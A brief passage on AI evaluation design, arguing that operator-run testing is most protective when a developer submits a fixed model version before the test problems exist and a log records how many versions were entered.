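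Operator-run evaluation protects best when the developer must submit a fixed version of the model before the problems exist. The log then shows how many versions the developer entered.
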